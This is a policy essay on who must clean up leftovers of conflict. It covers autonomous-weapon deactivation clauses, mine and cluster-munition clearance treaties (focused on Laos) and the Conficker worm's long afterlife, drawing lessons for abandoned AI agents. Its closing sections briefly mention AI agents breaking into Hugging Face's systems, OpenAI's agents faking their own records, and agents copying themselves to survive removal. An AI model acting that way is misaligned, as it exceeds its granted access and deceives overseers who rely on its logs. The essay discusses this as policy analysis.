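A mine explodes without anyone choosing the moment or the victim. A lethal autonomous weapon system can also attack without a human operator, but it identifies and selects its targets and may be able to travel to them. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones that can strike independently are already in use in some conflict zones, though not widely.

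The CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states that governments should ensure that such weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

| Text | Weapon | Requirement | Time limit | Failures allowed |
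|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Unanchored contact mine | Becomes harmless | One hour after its layer loses control | None stated |
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Anchored contact mine | Becomes harmless | As soon as it breaks loose | None stated |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine | Destroys itself | 30 days | 10% |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine | No longer works as a mine | 120 days | 1 in 1,000 |
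| CCW expert draft, 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapon | Can be deactivated, disables itself, or both | "Timely" | None stated |

The draft is much weaker than the mine rules. Because it says "and/or", a government could rely entirely on an operator's command to switch the weapon off. That will not work if the enemy has jammed the radio link or the operator is dead, and the 1907 rule dealt with this loss of control. The draft also sets no time limit that starts when contact ends, and it does not define "timely".

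Other measures in the same list would help somewhat by making a weapon easier to find after a battle. Governments should limit how long it operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make on its own. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention. But the draft uses "should" for all of these measures, and reserves "prohibited" for the worst uses of autonomous weapons. Although the listed measures "must be taken into account" in design and use, a government could still consider a self-destruct mechanism and decide against it.

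### Whether the clause survived in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their statements during and after the last week of meetings do not make clear whether the deactivation clause remained in the report.

On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, went through the main changes in a new draft. He had removed one paragraph, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The chair did not list the deactivation clause among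 the deletions.

But the draft was not yet final. That evening the delegations were due to negotiate informally over a group of paragraphs, including those on the human role, where the clause had appeared in 2025. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not show Austria naming the paragraphs. If the clause survived, it is probably near paragraph 36D, which Turkey referred to on 4 September when it discussed limits on a weapon's mission. The 2025 draft had placed those limits immediately before the deactivation clause.

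It would not be binding even if it survived. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day. At the meeting the following week, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

The definition the experts adopted could make an expiry rule harder to apply. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Aurel Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, so the parts of the "system"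 can change from one attack to the next.

If Sari is right, it is unclear what would have to deactivate. A missile could disable itself while the software that chose its target went on to direct another missile. This problem hardly arises for a mine, which is a single object, but it does arise for AI agents, because an expiry date on one part of an agent may not affect the others.

### The decision to keep talking until 2028

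The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed that it open negotiations on a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

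The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favourably. ABC News reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said the decision amounted to another two-year delay.

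The delay matters especially for self-destruct mechanisms, which are much easier to build into a weapon than to add after an army has bought thousands. Armies may fit them anyway, to protect their own troops or keep their technology out of enemy hands. But for at least the next two years, the CCW is unlikely to require them in autonomous weapons or to set an acceptable failure rate.

The governments that wanted binding rules could write their own treaty, as supporters of the mine ban did with the Ottawa Convention when the CCW's consensus rule blocked them. That treaty took little more than a year to finish. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a firm time limit and a maximum failure rate, but it would probably not bind the United States, Russia or Israel.

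## Who clears the explosives left by a war

Self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail, and most shells and bombs have none, so someone has to find and remove the explosives a war leaves behind. The army that used them knows what it fired and roughly where. The government that controls the land afterwards can reach them, and its people are the ones in danger. When that army belongs to a different government, four treaties divide the work between the two governments. The three concluded since 1997 put the main duty on the government that controls the land.

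### What each treaty requires

Article 3 of Amended Protocol II, the source of the 30-day and 120-day limits, makes each party to a conflict responsible for all the mines and booby traps it has used. Under Article 10, once active hostilities end, each party must deal "without delay" with the mines and booby traps in areas it controls. If it laid mines in an area it has since lost, it must give the party now in control the technical and material help needed to clear them, as far as that party allows. It therefore remains responsible for mines that another party will probably have to clear.

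Article 5 of the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, requires each member to destroy all such mines in mined areas under its jurisdiction or control, no matter who laid them. The deadline is ten years after the treaty takes effect for that member. A member that can't meet the deadline can ask the others to vote for an extension of up to ten years, and can ask again after that. Article 6 gives members the right to seek help with clearance and obliges those "in a position to do so" to provide it, but places no extra duty on a member that laid the mines.

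This rule covers mines laid by rebel groups that have disbanded and governments that have fallen. It also works when the country that laid the mines has not joined the treaty, as several of the largest military powers have not. But it can seem unfair to the country left with the mines. Egypt still has mines from the Second World War in its western desert, and one reason it has given for not joining is that the treaty places no duty on those who laid them.

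Protocol V to the CCW, adopted in 2003, covers most other explosives, such as shells, bombs and grenades, including stocks that an army abandons. Under Article 3, the party in control of the territory clears them. A party that used explosives there but does not control the territory must provide help "where feasible", such as money, equipment, staff or technical advice. Article 4 requires users to record what they fired or abandoned, as far as practicable, and to give that information to the party in control after the fighting. They can withhold information to protect "legitimate security interests". Article 5 requires the party in control to take feasible precautions, such as fences and warnings, until the explosives are cleared.

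The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 deals with weapons that scatter many small bomblets. Article 4 returns to the Ottawa model by giving the state in control ten years to clear the land, with extensions of up to five years at a time. It adds a paragraph about members that used these weapons before they joined, and "strongly encourages" them to help an affected member and to tell it what they dropped and where.

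| Treaty | Who must clear | What a user owes if it does not control the land | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | The party in control, though users stay responsible for their own mines | Technical and material help, if the party in control permits it | "Without delay" after hostilities |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | The state in control | The same as any other member | Ten years, extendable |
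| Protocol V, 2003: new remnants | The party in control | Help "where feasible", and records | "As soon as feasible" |
| Protocol V, 2003: older remnants | Nobody | The same as any other member | None |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | The state in control | Encouragement to help and to share records of past use | Ten years, extendable |

### Why Protocol V asks less of the user

In 2000 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a new protocol that would have made users of weapons clear the ones that failed to explode, or provide the help needed to clear them. Governments had practical reasons to resist. A user that cleared its own shells might have to send soldiers or contractors back into a country it had just been fighting, and that country could reasonably refuse to let them in. Where several armies had fired the same type of shell, nobody could prove which army had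 fired a particular one.

Cost was another reason. An unexploded shell is a malfunction, unlike a mine, which an army lays knowing that it will stay in the ground. Governments that expected to fight abroad did not want to take on an unknown cost for every malfunction, and any of them could block the text under the CCW's consensus rule. They could accept "where feasible" because it let whoever used the weapons judge what was feasible.

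The practical objections are good reasons not to make the user clear the explosives, but weaker reasons not to make it pay, since it could pay without sending anyone across a border. Proving which side left which explosives would still be difficult, but a treaty could have divided the cost according to how much each side fired.

Cost was a bigger concern for older remnants, because a retroactive duty would have covered explosives left by the bombing of Indochina and on the battlefields of two world wars. The negotiators therefore exempted "existing" remnants from Articles 3, 4 and 5. Article 7 instead gives members that are able to help a general duty to do so "as necessary and feasible".

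The United Nations text defines existing remnants as those that were in a country before the protocol took effect for that country. This definition penalises countries that join late. If a country joins a year after a war, all the shells left from that war count as existing remnants, even if the country that fired them had joined long before.

The United States joined Protocol V in 2009 and recorded its understanding that a peace settlement could divide the clearance duties differently. This could help an affected country if it is strong enough to demand better terms. Maresca, a Red Cross lawyer who wrote a history of the negotiations, thought the protocol could significantly reduce civilian casualties "if widely adhered to and fully implemented". But the text has so many qualifications that a user of explosives can adhere to it without doing very much.

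### Clearance, casualties and money

Teams cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a charity that clears explosives. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of this land. The cleared area was about 7% smaller than in 2024, when MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025) recorded a 26% fall from the year before. Some published figures are much higher, such as the 1,115 square kilometres for 2024 in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), but most of that seems to be land that teams released after surveys found no mines there.

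Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary of the annual report of the campaign against mines. Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria 1,602, according to the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country belongs to the Ottawa Convention. Myanmar's army and its opponents are still laying mines, and Syrians are returning to uncleared land. The totals are therefore a poor test of how well the convention's clearance duty works.

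Its members' own deadlines are a better test, and most members with mines have missed theirs. In 2014 they set a goal of finishing clearance by 2025. Oman finished that year, the first member to do so since 2020, and Croatia has since declared itself free of known mines, some three decades after its war. But only five countries had finished since 2014, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025). The target now seems to be 2030, according to a Landmine Monitor researcher quoted by UN News (2025).

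A deadline is still of some use even if it can be extended, because a government that needs more time has to explain how much contamination remains, set out a plan and ask the other members to approve it. Amended Protocol II and Protocol V have no comparable procedure, so a government that clears nothing under them has less to explain.

The situation is similar for cluster munitions. Clearance reached a record in 2025, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), but no treaty member was on track to meet its deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties in 2025. Attacks caused 946 of these and remnants caused 117, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), so even perfect clearance would have prevented only about 11% of the recorded casualties.

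Most funding for clearance is voluntary. Governments spent $4.3 billion on humanitarian demining from 2020 to 2024, according to the Associated Press's *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (2026). Affected countries paid about a fifth, and most of the rest came from the United States, Germany, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland. The list of donors has little to do with who used the weapons; Switzerland, for example, fought in none of these wars.

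Donors can also cut their funding or move it to newer wars, even though mines from the 1970s are still dangerous. Ukraine received a third of the money in 2024, while older programmes in Asia lost funding. Human Rights Watch reports that the US contribution fell by more than a third that year, even before Washington froze foreign aid in early 2025.

### Laos, fifty years after the bombing

The United States dropped more than two million tonnes of bombs on Laos between 1964 and 1973, including more than 270 million bomblets. It never controlled most of the land it bombed, and it had no troops there to clear up afterwards. Nobody knows how many bomblets failed to explode. The Lao government says as many as 30% may have, which would have left about 80 million.

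Laos has had the legal duty to clear cluster munition remnants since it joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its first deadline was in 2020, its second was in 2025, and its third is 1 August 2030. In *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026), Mine Action Review expects Laos to need several more deadlines.

The United States has no such duty. It has not joined the cluster munitions treaty, so even the encouragement to past users does not apply to it. The United States and Laos both belong to Protocol V, but these bomblets count as existing remnants, so the only treaty duty Laos can point to is the general one in Article 7. That duty sets no amount of help and applies equally to every other member able to give it.

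The United States estimates that it paid 71% of the cost of humanitarian clearance in Laos in 2025. The whole programme for unexploded ordnance had $51.7 million that year, slightly more than Laos says it needs for clearance and safety education. The Lao government pays the army's deminers and the regulator's staff outside the capital, and provides buildings and tax exemptions.

Laos therefore has a serious problem if the United States stops funding clearance. In January 2025 the American government ordered work to halt during the dry season, when teams usually clear the most land. It later resumed funding, and clearance for the year fell only 6%, to 67 square kilometres. But Laos has few other sources of money. British funding for one clearance group ended in April 2026, a few months after German funding for another, and a Norwegian grant also ended in 2026.

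By the end of 2025, surveys had confirmed about 2,540 square kilometres of contaminated land, which would take 38 years to clear at the 2025 rate. The confirmed area is still growing, because surveys added 189 square kilometres that year, almost three times as much as the teams cleared. Laos's plan for the five years to 2030 requires $225 million in foreign aid to clear 325 square kilometres and carry out more surveys. At that rate, roughly $690,000 per square kilometre, clearing the land already confirmed would cost about $1.8 billion.

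Laos bears little of the blame for the missed deadlines and does not seem to have neglected the work. Mine Action Review rates its programme as good, and in 2024 Laos accounted for about 85% of the land that treaty members cleared of cluster munitions. The treaty gave full responsibility for clearance to a government that did not cause the contamination and could not afford to remove it.

The work still saves lives. The teams destroyed 55,808 bomblets in 2025, more than a quarter of them on call-outs to individual finds rather than during systematic clearance. The Laotian Times' *Six Killed in UXO Accidents During 2025 as Clearance Operations Continue* (2026) reports 25 casualties in 2025, including six deaths.

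### What strike records are worth

The US military logged its bombing missions and later released the data, which lets analysts estimate the contamination in places that survey teams have not reached. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor cites an extrapolation of 8,470 square kilometres for all of Laos, more than three times the area surveys have confirmed. Clearing that much land at the 2025 rate would take about 126 years, so where the teams look first matters a great deal.

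Tetra Tech, an American contractor, has built a tool that combines the bombing data with the locations of earlier call-outs. Ten MAG teams tested it in 14 villages between January and April 2026. Of the bomblets they found, 95.5% were in areas the tool had predicted from both sources together. They found none in areas where only the old call-outs suggested contamination, which indicates that much of the tool's accuracy came from the bombing data. Mine Action Review cautions that the teams searched just 1.2 square kilometres, too little for Laos to adopt the tool nationally.

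A record can also stay useful for decades. In February 2023, fifty years after the ceasefire, villagers reported a bomblet a few hundred metres from the last recorded American cluster strike in Laos. It was the same model as those used in the strike, according to HALO Trust's *The Last Cluster Bomb*.

But at least 10% of the US records are probably missing, according to a warning from the Lao regulator reproduced in *Bomb data maps are an incomplete but essential source of information*, a page on a volunteer's website. The maps also omit missions by the Lao, Thai and South Vietnamese air forces and some secret American ones. The regulator tells readers not to assume that an area without recorded strikes is safe, and to consult local people.

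Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, mostly in the last days of the war, before Protocol V was in force. It did not give the United Nations usable strike data until May 2009. Until then, clearance teams had to work out the strike locations from residents' reports and what they could see on the ground. Bomblets had killed or injured more than 200 civilians and deminers by early 2008. Prompt records would have helped the teams decide where to start, but would not have prevented all of these casualties, because many people were hurt in the first weeks as they went home.

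Clearance teams need to keep good records too. Evans, who compared US bombing data with cleared sites in Laos for Norwegian People's Aid in 2014, concluded that teams should routinely and accurately record evidence of each strike. Many of the Lao national operator's records from 2004 to 2010 have wrong coordinates or were never copied from paper into the database, and analysts found more than 11,000 that needed attention. Staff had corrected over 10,000 of them by May 2026, but most of the rest require someone to go back to the site, and until that happens nobody can be sure which land is safe.

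### The states that left the Ottawa Convention

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Ottawa Convention between December 2025 and February 2026, the first members to do so. All five cited the growing military threat from Russia, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). In March 2025, Lithuania had also become the first member to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The Ottawa Convention still has 162 members because Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands recently joined.

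A state must give six months' notice to leave the treaty. If it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict ends. The five governments avoided this problem by leaving while at peace, but Ukraine could not because it was already at war. Its president announced a withdrawal in June 2025, and the government then tried to suspend the treaty for the duration of the war, which Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) describes as unlawful.

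The five states left so that they could lay mines in future, not to escape clearance work, since they had few or no minefields left to clear. They remain bound by Amended Protocol II, which makes them responsible for their own mines. They would presumably lay these on their own soil, which would make each state both the user and the government in control. It would therefore be clear who had to remove the mines, but there would be no ten-year deadline for doing so.

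The withdrawals show how little protection a treaty offers once a government decides that it needs the weapon. The ban on leaving during a war only stops governments that have not left before the war starts. People who will live near the mines in twenty years have an interest in the clearance deadline, but no say in whether their government meets it. OpenAI could drop its own rules for pausing dangerous tests without the six months' notice that the treaty requires. A law is harder for a company to escape, although it may be able to move its operations to another country.

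### What could carry over to software

By default, the treaties require whoever controls the ground to clear the explosives, and a similar rule would suit AI agents well. The duty would usually fall on the host, whose computers the agent runs on. A host can remove an agent without proving who sent it, as Hugging Face did with the agents that broke into its systems. The rule would also cover agents whose owners have died or dissolved, much as the Ottawa Convention covers mines laid by armies that no longer exist.

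One government usually controls the land where explosives remain, but an AI agent may run on one company's servers, use another's model and hold credentials from several more. A law would have to specify what each company must shut down or remove, and what happens when a host refuses, including whether the police may act on a private computer.

A duty on the host alone would leave the victim to pay, as the treaties do in Laos. A large cloud company could probably absorb the cost, but a school with one old server may be no better able to pay than the Lao government. The deployer should therefore have to help, and so should the developer if it hosts the model. "Where feasible" would be a poor phrase to copy. Governments had reason to worry about foreign soldiers crossing a border, but a deployer can usually help by revoking keys, sending a list of accounts and paying the bill. A law could require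 all three.

Records are easier to keep for agents than for bombs. A deployer can, with little effort, log every account an agent opens and every scheduled job it creates, and give each affected host the relevant part. Protocol V requires the handover only after the fighting ends, but a host would need the information while the agent is still active. The log also has to be kept where the agent can't edit it, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their own records.

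The slow timetable for clearing explosives does not carry over to AI agents. It is tolerable only because explosives mostly stay put and do not multiply. In Laos, floods and mudslides can carry them onto land that teams have already cleared. But once the fighting stops, the number of bomblets can only fall, so each cleared field is a lasting gain. Laos can start with the land that matters most. Its new ranking system gives each area up to 20 points on each of five criteria, including how poor the nearest village is and how many people would benefit.

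That approach would fail against an agent that copies itself. Removing 90% of the bomblets near a village makes it much safer, but if an agent's remaining copies can replace the ones removed, the same partial clearance may achieve very little. This is also true of copies of a stolen key, and a ten-year deadline would be useless in either case.

Searching for leftover software agents is much faster than searching for explosives. More than 2,100 people worked in clearance teams in Laos in 2025, many of them moving through vegetation a few metres at a time with metal detectors. A host can search thousands of machines in an afternoon, with no risk of injury, if it knows which file or credential to look for. However, the deployer may be the only one who can provide that information.

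## The Conficker worm after its makers stopped using it

Cleanup can be slow even when defenders know what to look for. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, and within months defenders had free removal tools and a log of the internet addresses of infected machines. Almost six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the worm's makers had abandoned them long before.

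Conficker is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed four weeks before the worm appeared, but about a third of computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. It joined the computers it infected into a botnet, a group of computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Conficker contained no AI, but like a leftover agent, it could keep acting with no one in charge.

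### From 250 addresses a day to 50,000

Malware often gets its instructions from a command server. Older botnets looked for that server at a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders learned to block. Conficker machines calculated a new list of 250 addresses every day. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran explain in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that each machine based this calculation on the date, which it took from a popular website. All machines with the same version of the worm therefore produced the same list.

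The makers could run the calculation too, so they needed to register only one of the day's 250 addresses and put a command server there, while defenders had to block them all. Before the makers changed the worm, this was "almost manageable manually", according to a participant who wrote about the effort for SecurityWeek.

| Variant | First seen | Addresses per day | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
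| A | November 2008 | 250, under 5 endings such as .com | Spread through the Windows flaw |
| B | December 2008 | 250, under 8 endings | Also spread through USB drives and weak passwords |
| C | February 2009 | 50,000, under more than 100 endings, from 1 April | Infected machines could pass updates directly to one another |
| E | April 2009 | None of its own | Installed fake antivirus software, then removed itself |

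When the worm went from generating 250 addresses a day to 50,000, the number defenders had to block in a year rose from about 91,000 to more than 18 million. Most of the new domain endings belonged to individual countries, each with its own rules. The longer lists also included more addresses already used by real websites. Even the short lists had included one owned by Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it before millions of infected machines tried to connect.

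Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses on the longer list, so one address that defenders missed would let the makers reach only about 1% of the machines that day. With the earlier variants, one missed address could let them reach every machine online. But variant C machines could also pass updates to one another, so reaching 1% might have been enough.

### The volunteers who blocked the addresses

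At first, researchers themselves bought addresses from the lists. By late January 2009, a security company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 a day at its own expense, according to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). The company pointed these addresses at sinkholes, which are servers run by defenders, so that infected machines would connect to those instead. A sinkhole records the time and the machine's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, but does not remove the malware from the machine.

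The Conficker Working Group formed at a meeting in Atlanta that February. Its members included Microsoft, antivirus companies, university researchers, and registries, which control who can register addresses under endings such as .com. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, contacted the national registries.

No law put the group in charge, so each registry decided what to do about its own domain ending. A few national registries would not block addresses without a court order. The worm used a new list of addresses every day, so even one day's delay could let its makers reach the infected computers. China's registry agreed quickly, and by some accounts took over addresses already in use without first checking who owned them. Elsewhere the group investigated each such address individually. It shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them when the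 owners complained.

The group also had no budget. Support Intelligence received some help from other companies, but its approach still depended too heavily on one person. ICANN then waived its fees, and most of the companies that sell addresses did not charge. Georgia Tech diverted resources from other projects to store the sinkhole data. Many members worked unpaid on nights and weekends, and registries covered their own staff costs. The group had good reason to worry about money. The company behind an earlier attempt to block a botnet called Srizbi could not afford to continue after about two weeks, and Srizbi's makers regained control.

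The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned The Rendon Group's lessons-learned report on the working group, *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The report draws on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, so it is largely the group's assessment of itself. The members considered keeping the botnet out of its makers' hands their biggest success and failing to clean the infected machines their biggest failure. Those who saw cleanup as one of the group's goals described it with phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". One member thought the group should never have attempted cleanup.

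The group was only partly successful. In March 2009 it failed to block two web addresses because of human error, and the makers used this to move more machines to variant C. In all, nearly a million machines moved to that variant. On 8 April the makers sent them variant E directly from machine to machine, which blocking web addresses could not prevent. The group kept control of most machines with variants A and B, which far outnumbered those with variant C.

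### What the self-removing variant left behind

Variant E installed fake antivirus software that cost its victims $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought it, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme. The variant was also programmed to remove itself on 3 May 2009. Piscitello reports that it deleted its main program that day but left a component that could still exchange updates with other infected machines. The Rendon Group describes this as a return to variant C.

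The makers may have rented the machines to another criminal group for a month and then taken them back. If so, the timer worked as the makers intended, but the owners' machines remained infected.

Variant E was the makers' last known update. By then Conficker could spread without them, because infected machines needed no orders to infect others. Cutting off the command servers stopped the makers from using most of the machines, but the worm kept spreading. In most countries the number of infections peaked only around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the group began blocking addresses.

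### Why nobody sent a removal command

Infected machines contacted the sinkholes every day, so the group could see which machines were infected, but it could not make them delete the worm. The makers had guarded against this by designing Conficker to run a download only if it carried a digital signature made with their secret key. Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, judged that forging the signature was practically impossible.

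Some researchers could probably also have reached the machines if they had been willing to break into them. Leder and Werner had found exploitable flaws in Conficker, but at the group's request left the details out of the public version of their paper. Several people described to The Rendon Group how an outsider might take over the botnet.

The law was one reason not to release a program that would disable Conficker on infected computers. Rodney Joffe, who came to lead the Conficker Working Group, complained in a Canadian newspaper in 2009 about a law against running programs on a computer without the owner's permission. He wrote that lawmakers had aimed it at criminals, but that it also stopped scientists and governments from releasing programs to disable malware.

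The other reason was the risk of damage. Conficker had infected medical equipment in American hospitals and more than 800 computers at hospitals in Sheffield, England. A removal command that crashed one computer in a thousand might be tolerable for home computers but not for one monitoring a patient, and an IP address does not reliably show which kind of computer is behind it.

Dittrich, Leder and Werner (2010) set out the case for acting anyway in *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets*. Many owners do not know that their machines are infected or cannot fix them, and the harm grows the longer an infection lasts. Antivirus programs have crashed computers too, and people still consider them worthwhile. But an owner normally chooses to install an antivirus program and knows which company to call if it goes wrong. A volunteer who sent a command would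 have had no permission, and the group had no fund to pay for any damage. The members were probably right to hold back. Authorities have since sent removal commands to other malware, using legal powers that the volunteers lacked.

### How quickly the infections disappeared

Conficker offered an unusual chance to measure cleanup because its makers had abandoned it and the main fixes were available by early 2009. In most botnets, attackers keep infecting new machines and evading countermeasures, so a change in size could be due to either the attackers or the defenders. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used Conficker to test whether national cleanup schemes worked.

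The study used the group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs covered almost every country, and the study analyzed 62 countries: most of the world's richer ones, plus others with many infected machines. It left out India, where many customers seem to share one IP address, and Malaysia, where the data had long gaps.

Counting infected machines was difficult because one machine can appear under many IP addresses. In Germany an address typically changes every 24 hours, while in the Netherlands a customer may keep the same one for months. Counting addresses over a week would have made Germany look much worse than it was, so Asghari and colleagues used the average number of different addresses seen in an hour. This misses machines that are switched off but still allows a fair comparison of how quickly the numbers fell. They removed the 10% of weekly readings furthest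 from the surrounding trend, since most sudden drops came from sinkhole failures. They also divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country:

- Before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- After the peak: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

In the first part, infections grow at a rate set by r and level off towards a ceiling, K, as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines; t₀ is the midpoint of that growth. In the second, they fall from a peak of H at time t_P by a constant percentage each week, with a larger γ meaning faster cleanup. The researchers also tried epidemic models, but these fitted less well and sometimes gave unstable results. The two-part curve explained at least 95% of the variation over time in every country.

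The median decay rate, γ, was 0.009 a week, meaning the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, the number halves about every year and a half and takes almost ten years to fall to 1% of its peak. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest.

Some of this decline came from people throwing old computers away rather than removing the worm. Conficker could infect machines running Windows XP and Vista, and in many countries infections declined more slowly than the use of those systems. Owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other owners to replace their computers.

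### The national centres

Several governments and internet industries had set up anti-botnet centres to speed up this work. An OECD report listed schemes in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Finland had run a similar one since 2005. The German centre, which the government partly funded, identified infected customers, notified them through their internet service providers, and offered removal tools and a call centre.

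Asghari and colleagues found that infections did not decline significantly faster in countries with centres than in those without. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54). Infections peaked at low levels in some countries with centres, but also in similar countries without them.

The centres worked mainly with ISPs, and the researchers found that in 2010 between 64% and 89% of the infected machines in the countries with schemes were on the networks of ordinary consumer ISPs. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands also said they had passed the Conficker data on to ISPs. The most likely explanation is that the ISPs did little with it because contacting customers costs money and the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

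That was a mistake, because a machine with Conficker was probably open to other malware too. The researchers compared their logs with those for GameoverZeus, a newer botnet that was still a serious threat, and found that 15% of its IP addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses may inflate this figure, but the overlap was still 6% when they compared the logs day by day.

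The study is stronger evidence against a large effect from the centres than against a small one, because so few countries ran schemes that the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The German centre opened only in 2010, and its staff said much of the country's response to Conficker came earlier. The study also did not adjust the rates of decline for other differences between countries.

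Software piracy and a country's general level of computer access and skills accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections, after adjustment for how many people used XP and Vista. Other things being equal, peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy rates as in those with low rates. These figures mainly show how widely the worm spread and are much weaker evidence of how fast anyone removed it.

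Two North American ISPs that contacted customers on their own initiative had relatively low infection peaks. But they told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. Licensing rules also prevented the ISPs from distributing removal tools directly, so they had to send customers to several websites.

### A job that belonged to nobody

By about 2015, more than 700,000 IP addresses were still routinely contacting Conficker's command addresses, according to DomainTools, an internet data company. CyberScoop (2017) quotes researchers at the security company Trend Micro who expected the worm to last as long as organisations kept old, unpatched systems on their networks. The number today should be much lower. If a million machines were infected in late 2014 and the number fell by 23% a year (the slow end of the range), about 40,000 would remain at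 the end of 2026. This estimate is rough, since the last infected machines may be ones that nobody replaces.

Each party that could have helped remove Conficker faced an obstacle or had little incentive to act. Owners controlled their machines but often didn't know they were infected, because Conficker used little computing power and blocked access to security websites. Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2009, but Conficker switched off automatic updates, and many people with pirated copies of Windows had already done so. An ISP could match an IP address to a customer but would have had to pay for the call to that customer. The Working Group had the logs, but most owners had never heard of it. One member told The Rendon Group that there was money in cleaning up particular ISPs' networks but none in cleaning up the internet as a whole.

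Blocking the addresses also made cleanup seem less urgent. In February 2014 Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, stopped its own monitoring for Conficker, partly because the threat was low and the system produced only a handful of alerts a day. That was reasonable for one network, but many machines elsewhere were still infected, so someone had to keep the makers from registering a new address. Some national registries had already tired of blocking variant C by 2010. ISPs saved money by leaving the machines infected, while registries and sinkhole operators had to keep paying to contain the worm, with no end date.

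Asghari and colleagues recommended that ISPs commit to acting on sinkhole data even when a botnet is no longer a direct threat, and that cleanup schemes help fund sinkholes for the long term. They also wanted security updates to install by default, even on unlicensed copies of software, to reach people who ignore warnings. Today Shadowserver, a nonprofit that took part in the Working Group, helps police and national response teams notify millions of malware victims a day, but the owners of infected machines still have to clean them.

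A developer that cuts off a leftover AI agent's access to its model could create the same problem, because the deployer would have less reason to look for whatever the agent left behind. A duty to clean up would need to fall on a specific party and continue after the agent had stopped.

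## Police removal of malware from private computers

The volunteers who contained Conficker decided against sending a removal command, partly because they had no permission to run anything on other people's computers. Antivirus companies hold back for the same reason. One of them, F-Secure, explained in April 2011 that malware often includes a command to uninstall itself, but that sending it would legally count as "unauthorized use", which F-Secure believed only governments could authorise. The US government took a first, cautious step that week. Ten years later, the FBI was deleting malware from computers without asking their owners.

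### Coreflood in 2011

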